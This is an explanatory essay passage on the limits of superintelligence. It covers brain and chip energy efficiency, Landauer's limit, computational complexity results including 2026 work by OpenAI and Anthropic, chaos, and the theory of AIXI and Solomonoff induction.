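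Carlsmith shows how a method like his can overestimate by applying it to a computer chip. Someone who didn't understand the chip might allow one FLOP for every transistor at every tick of the clock. For Nvidia's V100 this gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP a second, but the chip performs about 10^14, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. Carlsmith finds the reasons for lower numbers more convincing overall. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP a second is enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%. The brain's power supply supports that upper figure, since 20 watts allows only about 7 × 10^20 FLOP a second at ten bit erasures per FLOP. This doesn't prove the figure, because nobody knows how many bits the brain erases, and some of what it does might take a great deal of computing to simulate digitally.

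### How efficient ordinary chips can become

An ordinary chip stores a bit as electric charge and turns nearly all of the stored energy into heat when the bit changes. Ho and colleagues estimated how far engineers could reduce this waste without switching to reversible designs. A transistor has to hold perhaps 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy to keep thermal noise from flipping its bit. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes at least 30 transistor switching events, and might take 3,000 once the control circuits are included. Each time a transistor switches, it also has to charge a wire. Lowering the voltage saves energy, but below about 0.1 volts the circuits would make so many errors that correcting them would probably cancel the savings.

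Ho and colleagues combined these ranges and estimated a maximum of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. Each operation would still use about 74,000 times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. Adjusted for numerical precision, the ceiling is about 200 times the efficiency of the H100, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000 times. Nvidia has narrowed this gap somewhat since the H100 came out in 2022. The computer scientist Tim Dettmers argues that useful hardware gains will run out before the ceiling is reached, but his argument concerns near-term engineering. The ceiling doesn't apply to reversible chips, chips with optical connections, or designs that merge memory with processing.

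An H100 uses 700 watts to perform about 10^15 16-bit FLOP a second, which matches Carlsmith's central estimate for one brain. We can use these numbers to estimate how many brains' worth of arithmetic a data centre could do on one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

| Technology | Brains' worth of arithmetic from one gigawatt |
|---|---|
| H100 chips | 1.4 million |
| Ordinary chips at their estimated ceiling, 4-bit | 4.7 billion |
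| Landauer's limit, ten erasures per FLOP | 35 trillion |

Every row could be 100 times too high or too low, given the range of Carlsmith's estimates, and no row includes power for cooling.

A machine also needs enough memory. Cannell points out that a 2021 graphics chip could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. Running one such network would take about 1,000 chips, but those chips could run about 1,000 copies at once. The memory shortage therefore makes a single artificial brain expensive to run, but has much less effect on the cost per brain of running many.

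### Is the brain already close to the limit?

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the brain uses about half a million times as much energy as thermodynamics requires, which is close to the 700,000 calculated above. Cannell replied that a realistic limit is far stricter, and that for its size, the brain is within about a factor of ten of that limit. If he is right, engineers will have used up most of the possible gains in efficiency by the time they match the brain, which leaves less room for a sudden leap in AI afterwards.

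Cannell's argument includes energy uses that the simple calculation leaves out. At Landauer's minimum energy, a bit is nearly as likely to be wrong as right, so he allows about 50 times as much for a reliable one. He then treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and counts the energy of one bit for every tile. On this model, the brain's wiring needs around 1 watt. He also assumes that synapses multiply by analogue means, using about 100,000 charged particles for each precise multiplication, which adds another 0.1 to 1 watt. By his estimate, the brain uses about 10 watts for computation, so it could save little energy.

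A response on the same forum, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, disputes all three energy requirements. Holding a bit reliably does take more energy, but a well-designed machine could recover most of that energy when it erased the bit. Synapses may be analogue, but a computer can multiply digitally, which has a much lower theoretical minimum energy. Moving a bit doesn't erase it, so wiring has no minimum energy requirement. A hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy.

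In a prize contest on the question, one winner compared Cannell's wiring claim with a real cable. Cannell's lower bound for sending one bit one millimetre was about 10 femtojoules (10^-14 joules). A 100-metre coaxial cable, carrying as much data as its signal and noise allow, would lose only about 0.05 femtojoules. This shows that physics imposes no such minimum, although the cable is too thick to replace the microscopic wires on a chip. Steven Byrnes, another winner, also rejected the tile model, because the voltage on a short wire rises almost everywhere at once and no bit is copied from tile to tile. The organiser had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, but reported in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* having become much more sceptical of it.

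Cannell replied that he had meant conventional, irreversible computers, and agreed that he should have said so more consistently. This narrower claim is better supported. If the brain does 10^15 FLOP a second on 20 watts, it does 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. The maximum efficiency that Ho and colleagues calculated for conventional chips is about 90 times that for 4-bit operations and about 6 times that for 16-bit ones. The brain's efficiency may well be within one or two orders of magnitude of the best possible conventional chip's, though it is much further from Landauer's limit.

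Even if the brain were perfectly efficient, larger machines could still do much more computing. A limit on efficiency caps computing per watt, but not total power. The brain evolved under limits on energy and head size that don't apply to a data centre.

Cannell estimates that a brain-like machine running 1,000 times as fast as a person would draw about 10 kilowatts. A thousand of these would draw 10 megawatts, as much as a modest data centre, and do a million years' worth of human thinking each year. At the 2023 US industrial price of about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost around $9 million a year.

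Heat makes it harder to speed a machine up than to build more machines. Cannell calculates that a brain-sized machine running a million times as fast as a brain would draw about 10 megawatts and become hotter than the surface of the Sun. A critic replied that his formula assumes the machine loses heat only by radiation, whereas chips and brains both pass heat to a moving fluid. Engineers could also spread the machine out. At 1,000 times human speed, it could be hundreds of metres wide without longer signal delays, relative to its speed of thought, than a brain has.

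### Measuring intelligence per joule

A chip can do arithmetic efficiently while the program it runs learns very little. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) therefore proposes measures of how efficiently a system learns and acts. It measures learning by the bits of new information about the structure of its surroundings that a system stores per joule, and action by the bits of control over the future that the system gains per joule. A robot that can reliably bring about any one of eight distinguishable outcomes has three bits of control.

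Landauer's limit caps learning at 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule at room temperature for a system that keeps reusing the same memory. A reversible machine with an endless supply of blank memory could instead store information while giving off almost no heat, but blanking that memory would have used the energy earlier.

Takahashi and Hayashi compare two versions of Pythia, an openly available language model. The larger version predicts text better, so it needs only 2.98 bits to encode each token (a word or part of one), compared with 3.44 for the smaller. Over a billion tokens, this saves about 450 million bits. Training the larger version took an estimated 4.4 billion joules more, so the saving was about 0.1 bits per extra joule, 21 orders of magnitude below the cap.

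That gap is a poor guide to how much AI could improve, because the choice of a billion tokens was arbitrary. With a trillion tokens, the same two models would score 100 bits per joule. Takahashi and Hayashi accept that their numbers are meaningful only relative to a chosen test, and recommend using them to compare systems under the same rules.

Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, divides a system's power use by its score on a weighted set of tasks. Perrier derives a minimum power by assuming that intelligence cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the number of irreversible operations, on the grounds that planning involves merging and overwriting possible histories. Bennett's result makes this doubtful, since a reversible computer could produce the same plan and keep the histories. There is still no accepted physical limit on intelligence per joule.

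### How much room is left

In a research note for the organisation Forethought, Davidson and colleagues estimated how far effective compute could grow before it reached physical limits. They did not account for regulation or other human constraints, and they described their methods as rough.

The largest factor in Davidson and colleagues' estimate is software, at 13 orders of magnitude. They put a human lifetime of learning at 10^24 FLOP, which is 10^15 FLOP a second for about 30 years, and guessed that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10^29 FLOP. If each of the model's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, the brain would be 100,000 times as efficient a learner, or five orders of magnitude. They add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for data and algorithms better than the brain's, based on work by Davidson that was unpublished at the time. The total is 9 to 17, with a midpoint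 of 13.

The guess of 10^29 FLOP for GPT-6 assumed that the jump in computation from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. That looks high, since outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and the largest training runs of 2025 at a few times 10^26. A run of 10^29 FLOP would take a million H100s more than three years, running nonstop. If GPT-6 took 10^27 FLOP instead, the same method would give 11 orders of magnitude for software. The figure for human learning also depends on Carlsmith's estimate, so it could be off by a factor of 100 in either direction.

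Davidson and colleagues put today's chips at about 10^13 FLOP per joule and the maximum at Landauer's limit at 3 × 10^19. The ratio is 3 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude, which they round down to 6. They assume that each FLOP erases ten bits. If it erased 300, the room for improvement would be only about 5 orders of magnitude. Reversible computing could raise the maximum.

The next factor is energy on Earth. AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity when the note appeared. Davidson and colleagues suppose that this share could rise a hundredfold and that solar power could multiply the world's energy supply by 3,000. Together these make a factor of 300,000, or 5.5 orders of magnitude, which they round to 5. The solar figure is extreme, since it would mean capturing around a third of the sunlight that strikes the planet if the starting point is all the energy people use, about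 2 × 10^13 watts. Collecting the Sun's whole output in space would add another factor of a billion, or 9 orders of magnitude.

Rounding down twice lowered the published totals by about one order of magnitude:

| Source of growth | Published estimate | Before rounding | Published running total | Recomputed running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 13 | 13.0 | 13 | 13.0 |
| Chips, up to Landauer's limit | 6 | 6.5 | 19 | 19.5 |
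| Energy on Earth | 5 | 5.5 | 24 | 25.0 |
| The rest of the Sun's output | 9 | 9.0 | 33 | 34.0 |

All figures are in orders of magnitude. The extra decimal place shows the effect of rounding, but the estimates are far less precise than that. With the full range for software, the total on Earth is between 21 and 29.

The software estimate is the least certain part and depends little on physics. Without it, chips and energy on Earth still allow about 12 orders of magnitude more computation than AI used in early 2025. With ordinary chips at the limit calculated by Ho and colleagues, the figure would be about 8 orders of magnitude. Either amount is far more than a million human-level programs would need. Some problems would still be unsolvable for reasons of logic and complexity, however much energy a machine had.

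## What would stay out of reach of any superintelligence?

Some things would be impossible even for a superintelligence with enormous computing power. Genewein and colleagues write that such a system would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". Besides the physical limits on energy, speed and memory, they list limits from logic, computational complexity, imperfect knowledge, the time that real events take, and the difficulty of rearranging matter.

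These limits would make superintelligence impossible only if they lay close to human ability, though sceptics sometimes cite them as evidence that it is impossible. DeepMind's definition compares a machine with tens of thousands of human experts. The experts face the same limits, so a problem that neither they nor the machine can solve gives them no advantage.

### Questions no program can always answer

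In 1936 Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a second program that runs the checker on the second program's own code, then runs forever if the answer is that it will stop, and stops if the answer is that it will run forever. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no such checker can exist.

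Gödel's theorem, which Penrose used against machine intelligence, puts a similar limit on proof. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, survey dozens of related theorems. One of them, Rice's theorem, extends Turing's result to almost any question about what a program does. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that such results rule out 100% guarantees of security. A superintelligence trying to verify its successor would face the same problem, although it could choose a design simple enough to analyse.

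These theorems rule out a single method that works in every case, but people can still settle many individual cases. In 2024 an online group, the Busy Beaver Challenge, finished working out which of the roughly 17 trillion possible Turing machines with five internal states ever stop when started with a blank memory. Other researchers have designed a machine with fewer than 1,000 states that stops only if the standard axioms of mathematics contradict themselves. If the axioms are consistent, they cannot prove that this machine runs forever. Nobody knows where between these sizes the unprovable cases begin, so a superintelligence may be able to settle many cases that people have not.

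### Problems that take too long

Some problems are solvable in principle, but every known method can take impossibly long. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, explains that trying every combination of values for n variables takes 2^n steps, and that an algorithm published in 1985 reduced this to about 1.618^n.

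With 300 variables there are 2 × 10^90 combinations. Even Lloyd's imaginary one-kilogram computer, at 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second, would need about 10^22 times the age of the universe to try them all. With a million times as much computing power, exhaustive search could handle only 20 more variables in the same time, and the 1985 algorithm only 29 more.

3-SAT belongs to a class of problems, called NP, whose solutions are easy to check. It is among the hardest in the class, because a fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP. "Fast" means the time grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe no fast method for 3-SAT exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

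### Perfect chess and good chess

Complexity theorems usually describe how long it takes to get an exact answer in the worst case. Genewein and colleagues note that approximate solutions often work well and need far less computation.

Perfect play in chess is one example. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that the time needed for perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board. The ordinary board has about 5 × 10^44 possible positions. A one-gigawatt data centre with 1.4 million H100 chips would take about 10^16 years to work through them, even at one operation per position. Nobody knows a shortcut that would make perfect play feasible.

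However, playing chess far better than any human takes little computation. IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, a program on a mobile phone, won a tournament with a performance rating above any human's highest official rating while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails in chess and almost every other realistic domain, and that progress comes from searching more efficiently.

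The same is true of 3-SAT. Programs for checking chip designs routinely solve formulas with millions of variables, because these formulas have a structure that the hardest ones lack.

Some problems are hard in typical cases too, and designers of encryption look for these. A conventional computer that used the Sun's entire output to try every 256-bit key, erasing only one bit per key at Landauer's limit, would need about 3 × 10^22 years. To read a message encrypted with such a key, a superintelligence would have to find a flaw in the cipher or steal the key.

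Approximate answers can also be hard to guarantee. The Max Cut problem is to divide a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A fast method guarantees at least 87.8% of the best possible number. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture has similar consequences for a whole range of optimisation problems. A program may still do much better than 87.8% on the networks people care about.

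### Limits that moved in 2026

Some supposed limits are only conjectures. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which any algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) time in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is a fixed constant greater than zero. If this is true, each extra variable multiplies the worst-case time by at least some fixed factor. Researchers have used this assumption to derive hundreds of limits on other problems.

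OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, and Anthropic soon published its own refutation. Genewein and colleagues list these as "candidate refutations", but the result is now better supported. OpenAI supplied a proof in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs, and other researchers have simplified the argument. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) extends the speed-up to a general model of computation in which a machine may guess at each step.

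According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm's time grows roughly as 2 to the power of n log log n / √(log n). Each variable's average contribution to the exponent therefore falls as formulas get larger, but extremely slowly. The algorithm doesn't improve on the best methods for some other famous problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

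At least one limit that depended on the hypothesis no longer holds. Cluster Editing asks whether at most k changes to a list of similar pairs can sort the items into clean groups. Researchers had used the hypothesis to rule out an algorithm whose running time grows less than exponentially with k, but *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) provides one. Most of the other limits need only a small adjustment. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show that many still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under an older conjecture from 1990. For example, that conjecture still rules out a running time of 2^(n^0.99).

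The refutation has no practical use so far. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates that even an improved version of the algorithm would beat the best older methods only on formulas with more than about 2^8,600,000,000 variables. No algorithm built on the same plan could beat them on formulas with fewer than about 2^6000 variables. The observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms, so a superintelligence would need a different kind of algorithm to benefit.

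Other results established limits. Multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, takes up most of the computing in present AI systems. The school method for two n-by-n matrices needs about n^3 operations. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and others had reached about 2.371 by 2024, as Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The exponent cannot be below 2, because the answer has n^2 entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

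In October 2026 OpenAI proved that matrix multiplication can achieve an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. The proof showed that suitable algorithms exist but did not construct one. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) then gave an explicit algorithm, and *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) derived the bound with different mathematical tools. On November 24 OpenAI proved that no algorithm can have a lower exponent.

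The second proof also gives a minimum number of operations for each size of matrix. At n = 10,000, any arithmetic method needs at least 500 million multiplications or divisions, whereas the school method uses a trillion multiplications. However intelligent a machine is, it cannot reduce the school method's trillion by more than a factor of 2,000. It could still look for ways to solve its problems with fewer or smaller matrices.

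Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a further limit, VP ≠ VNP, on November 23. It concerns the permanent, a value calculated from the entries of a matrix. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis had lowered Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and the proof of VP ≠ VNP raised it to 96% (*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson, 2026).

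### Chaos and the limits of forecasting

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the errors in a forecast double every day, and the forecast becomes useless once they have grown about a thousandfold. That takes ten days, because 2^10 is 1,024. Each millionfold improvement in the precision of the instruments would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because 2^20 is about a million.

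How much this matters depends on how fast errors double. If they double every second, a millionfold gain in precision extends the forecast by 20 seconds. For the orbits of the inner planets, where errors double every three or four million years, the same gain extends it by around 70 million years.

The weather is probably less predictable than the example suggests. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in the smallest air movements grow fastest and then spread to larger ones. On his account, even nearly perfect measurements would give useful forecasts for only a few weeks. Today's forecasts of daily weather are useful for up to about ten days, so the limit for weather is fairly close to what people can already do with computers.

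A superintelligence could often manage without long forecasts. A cyclist who cannot predict every wobble a minute ahead can still stay upright by correcting each one as it happens. Similarly, a system that keeps measuring and adjusting needs to predict only as far ahead as its next correction.

### Experiments and construction

A laboratory mouse lives for two or three years, so even a very fast thinker would need about that long to find out whether a drug given from birth extends a mouse's life. The same test in people would take decades, unless researchers found an early sign that reliably predicted how long someone would live.

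A superintelligence could save time by running many trials at once and choosing better candidates to test. If human researchers needed five successive three-year trials to find a drug that worked, and a superintelligence needed only one, it would finish in three years instead of 15. It could also replace some trials with simulations, but Genewein and colleagues expect this to be difficult for organisms, economies and societies, which may be too complex to simulate precisely enough.

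Construction also takes time. A superintelligence that designed a better chip in an afternoon might still wait years for a factory to make it. Genewein and colleagues add that some logically possible arrangements of matter cannot be made with finite space and energy.

### Could a superintelligence cure ageing?

Genewein and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular feat, such as curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. A theorem about every possible program, or about the hardest 3-SAT formulas, doesn't directly apply to human cells. To show that ageing can't be cured, somebody would have to show that every possible treatment must fail.

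The hydra, a small freshwater animal, shows little sign of ageing in the laboratory, so living tissue can apparently renew itself for a very long time. That doesn't establish that anyone could make a human body do the same. A system might be unable to do this and still count as a superintelligence.

### Does superintelligence require a perfect simulation?

The technology writer James Laforte argues in *Why Artificial Superintelligence May Be Fundamentally Impossible* that superintelligence is impossible because it would have to produce accurate knowledge without testing it in the real world. To invent a new material on the first try, for example, it would need a perfectly accurate simulation of everything that might matter, which he reasons would take infinite computing power.

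Laforte is right that a perfect simulation is out of reach. Brcic and Yampolskiy cite a theorem that nothing inside the universe can model the universe completely. But a system doesn't have to be perfect to outperform people. If one candidate material in 1,000 works, and a system can produce a shortlist where one in ten works, a laboratory will need about ten tests to find one that works instead of about 1,000.

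The same goes for control. Brcic and Yampolskiy discuss the good regulator theorem, under which the simplest of the best possible controllers must contain a model of the system it controls. They note that a controller that is only good enough need not contain one. For example, a thermostat keeps a room comfortable without simulating the air.

Laforte also defines superintelligence much more strictly than DeepMind does. He thinks "supercharged general intelligence" is not far off, and he compares it to millions of the smartest people in a field working around the clock. A system with that ability in virtually every field would probably count as a superintelligence under DeepMind's definition, even if people still had to test its ideas.

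## Is there a method that would work if computing were unlimited?

With unlimited computing, a program could play perfect chess by working through every possible game. Driving a car would still be hard, because somebody would first have to define the problem precisely, as Hutter pointed out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). AIXI is his attempt to define and solve the problem for all tasks at once. The other well-known brute-force proposal is to simulate evolution, which produced human intelligence.

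### Predicting with every possible program

AIXI builds on a theory of prediction that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Suppose someone sees a sequence of 0s and 1s and has to predict the next digit. Solomonoff's method treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what is producing the sequence. At the start, a program L bits long has a weight of 2^-L, which is the chance of writing it by flipping a coin L times. Each extra bit halves the weight, so shorter programs get more weight. This is a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable.

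As the data arrive, the method discards every program that has mispredicted a bit and takes a weighted vote among the rest. Suppose three programs fit the data so far. One is 10 bits long and outputs 1 next. The other two are 12 bits long, and one outputs 1 while the other outputs 0. The weights are in the ratio 4:1:1, so the probability of a 1 is 5/6. If the next bit is 0, only one program remains. This is a simple case of Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Programs that make uncertain predictions lose weight gradually instead of all at once.

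The method makes few mistakes. Suppose a program K bits long generates the sequence, and the method always predicts the bit with more weight behind it. Each mistake eliminates at least half the remaining weight. The weights add up to at most 1 at the start, and the true program's weight stays at 2^-K, so there can be at most K mistakes. A 1,000-bit program could generate a trillion bits, and the method would get at most 1,000 of them wrong.

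### From prediction to action

Hutter added actions and rewards. His agent acts, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and then acts again. Each program q is now a hypothesis about the agent's whole world, which takes in actions and puts out observations and rewards. A policy p is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. At each step, AIXI finds the policy that maximises

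Σ_q 2^(−L(q)) × V(p, q)

and takes that policy's next action. The sum covers every program q that fits everything the agent has done and observed so far. L(q) is the program's length in bits, and V(p, q) is the total reward that policy p would collect in world q from now until a chosen future time.

Under the formula, the agent lists every program that fits its experience. For each policy, it calculates the reward under each program, multiplies that reward by the program's weight and adds up the results. It then takes the first action of the policy with the highest total, and repeats the calculation after the next observation.

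Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because an experiment scores well if the information it provides is likely to raise later rewards. The designers still have to choose the rewards and how far ahead to count them.

### The sense in which AIXI is optimal

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Hutter turned the same idea into a measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They had examined some 70 informal definitions and concluded that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. The Legg-Hutter score of a policy p is

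Υ(p) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(p, μ)

Here μ ranges over all computable environments, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces μ, and V(p, μ) is the policy's expected reward in μ, scaled from 0 to 1. The score is an average over every world a computer could simulate, with simpler worlds counting for more.

AIXI has the highest possible score, almost by definition, because it maximises this same average, but it doesn't get the best result in every world. Hutter gives the example of two worlds. In one, taking action 1 first leads to full reward forever and taking action 0 first leads to none. In the other, the results are reversed. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in cannot be sure of doing well.

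The score also does not account for computing time. Legg and Hutter considered adding a resource limit to their definition, but thought it either superfluous or wrong. AIXI, for instance, would need very little experience to learn to break a common form of encryption, because the code-breaking procedure has a short description, but running that procedure could take longer than the age of the universe. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that leaving out computing time makes the score a poor test of real systems.

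### Why no computer can run AIXI

To use the formula, a computer would have to determine which programs fit the agent's experience. Some programs run forever without producing their next output, and Turing's halting result means that no method can identify all of them. A computer could run every program for longer and longer, and its choice of action would eventually settle on the right one, but nobody could tell when that had happened.

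*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit whose predicted probability is no higher than the other's. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns it. The same proof applies to a human brain if its workings are computable.

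Hutter's bounded version, AIXItl, avoids the halting problem by considering only programs up to l bits long and stopping each one after t steps. It works like this:

1. Before it starts, the computer goes through every possible proof up to a chosen length. It keeps the programs for which it finds a proof that they never overestimate their future reward.
2. It discards any program longer than l bits.
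3. At each step, it runs every remaining program for at most t steps. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward to come.
4. The computer takes the action with the highest estimate.

The proofs prevent AIXItl from choosing a bad program because of an inflated estimate. Hutter showed that, judged by these estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. If such a program can outperform people, AIXItl will match it, even if nobody knows which program it is.

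The proof requirement is a serious restriction. Hutter acknowledges that a program might choose well but take far too long to justify its choices. This problem seems likely to affect anything like a modern neural network, since nobody can prove much about how such networks will behave.

### The cost of trying every program

Each step of AIXItl takes on the order of t × 2^l operations. The table shows how long a one-gigawatt data centre with 1.4 million H100 chips would take to run every program of a given length for one operation each.

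| Program length | Number of programs | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10^30 | 29 years |
| 200 bits | 1.6 × 10^60 | 4 × 10^31 years |
| 400 bits (50 bytes) | 2.6 × 10^120 | 6 × 10^91 years |
| 8,000 bits (1 kilobyte) | 2 × 10^2408 | 4 × 10^2379 years |

Lloyd estimated in *Computational capacity of the universe* that all the matter in the observable universe can have performed no more than about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang. He took the energy of that matter, applied the Margolus-Levitin limit on operations per second, and multiplied by the universe's age. A computer made of all that matter and running since the Big Bang could therefore not have performed even one operation on each 400-bit program. The estimate is rough, but even if it were 1,000 times too low, the limit on program length would rise by only ten bits.

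Fifty bytes is less than a line of text, and even a minimal program for training a language model takes a few thousand bytes. The search for proofs takes even more computation, because a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program, and the number of candidates doubles with every added bit. Hutter expected that it would be very difficult to remove the factor of 2^l without giving up universality.

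Researchers have built practical agents by greatly simplifying the method. In 2011, Joel Veness, Hutter and others replaced the set of all programs with a small family of simple models and sampled possible futures instead of checking them all. Their agent learned noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a limited version of Pac-Man, but we can infer little from its abilities about what the full method would do.

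### Which programming language?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so AIXI needs a reference machine, a universal computer that determines which program each string of bits represents. Changing the machine can worsen prediction only by a limited amount, because any universal machine can run an interpreter for any other. The change adds at most the interpreter's length to K, and at most that many mistakes.

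Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that AIXI has no such protection. They constructed a machine that gives most of the weight to a world that is normal as long as the agent follows a particular policy, but gives zero reward forever after a single departure. AIXI then sticks to the policy unless the policy's expected reward is close to zero, so it never finds out whether the threat is real. The policy can be terrible. For example, AIXI can be stuck with one that predicts only every third bit correctly, even though guessing at random would earn more.

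The Legg-Hutter score of this AIXI can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible when measured on an ordinary machine. There is also a machine on which a policy of doing nothing gets almost the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine.

They regard these machines as unnatural, and nobody would pick one by accident. But there is no accepted definition of a natural machine that would exclude them. Designers could make the agent depend less on its starting assumptions by having it explore more, but trying everything may lead it to do something fatal.

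Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, suggest choosing a reference machine with access to all the information its users already have, such as the contents of the internet. The text of *Hamlet* then has a very short description, because a program can look it up. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better only if its code contains information about the data that the users lacked. For example, a predictor with next year's football results written into it would do better, but nobody yet knows the results needed to write it.

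This is a good answer for prediction, though it takes as given whatever information people have. It doesn't solve the problem of the threatening world, because an agent that always follows its policy never collects the data that would correct it.

### An agent outside its own world

AIXI considers only computable worlds but is not itself computable, so it cannot correctly represent a world that contains itself or another copy of AIXI. In the formula, the agent is outside the world, sending in actions and getting back observations, but a real machine has hardware that its own actions can damage. Hutter gives the example of a robot that works perfectly until its battery runs out, when it is too late to learn about charging.

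Researchers have proposed several repairs. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends one that uses a "reflective oracle", a mathematical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. AIXI agents with this device can include one another among their hypotheses. A variant called Self-AIXI is also uncertain about its own policy and has to predict it.

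*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends this to groups of agents. Each agent treats itself as part of the universe it predicts, so it predicts its own actions along with everything else. Its choices then become evidence about what similar agents will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If two identical copies of an agent play this game, each can infer that the other will make the same choice, and cooperate.

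These repairs answer much of the conceptual objection, but they don't make the method computationally feasible. An ordinary computer can't supply a reflective oracle exactly. The best available procedure approaches the oracle's answers in the limit, with the same uncertainty about when it has reached them.

### All computable worlds, or this one?

A useful superintelligence must perform well in the actual world, but the Legg-Hutter score is a weighted average of performance across all computable worlds. Most of the weight goes to very simple worlds, which may have little in common with ours. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to measure performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for these weights.

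Genewein and colleagues reply that a specialised system may well beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, but AIXI must eventually do better as the tests become broader. Once AIXI has enough experience, that experience also matters more than its starting weights. An AIXI that had already learned from humanity's scientific records would have ruled out nearly all the worlds that look nothing like this one. With a sensible reference machine, it would very probably meet DeepMind's definition of superintelligence. No theorem guarantees this, because the results about optimal action are all about average performance.

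### Does pretraining approximate the ideal predictor?

Developers make large language models mainly by pretraining, which means adjusting a neural network until it predicts text well. Some researchers think pretraining approximates Solomonoff's method. If they are right, there is a theoretical reason to expect the present approach to produce very capable systems.

Li and Teng (2026) set out the basis for this idea in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. Suppose each training text comes from a source picked at random from a collection. The model with the lowest possible average error would use the beginning of a text to infer which sources are likely, and predict the rest accordingly. If the collection contained every possible program, weighted by length, this model would be Solomonoff's predictor. In 2024, Grau-Moya and colleagues implemented a limited version by training networks on the output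 of random programs.

Genewein and colleagues add that the predictor can, in principle, do most of what AIXI does, with planning added to it. They see no fundamental theoretical barrier to reaching superintelligence with the current approach, but they call the arguments for this "neither complete nor conclusive".

One gap is that human writing is not the output of randomly chosen programs. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that training fits a model to the mixture of data its developers selected, which doesn't produce a weighted mixture of all programs. There is some evidence that networks favour simple patterns anyway. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that a disproportionate share of a large network's possible settings compute functions that a much smaller network could also compute. Sterkenburg gives such findings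 little weight, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's method for some choice of reference machine. He thinks researchers should ask which patterns a given network favours, and when that helps.

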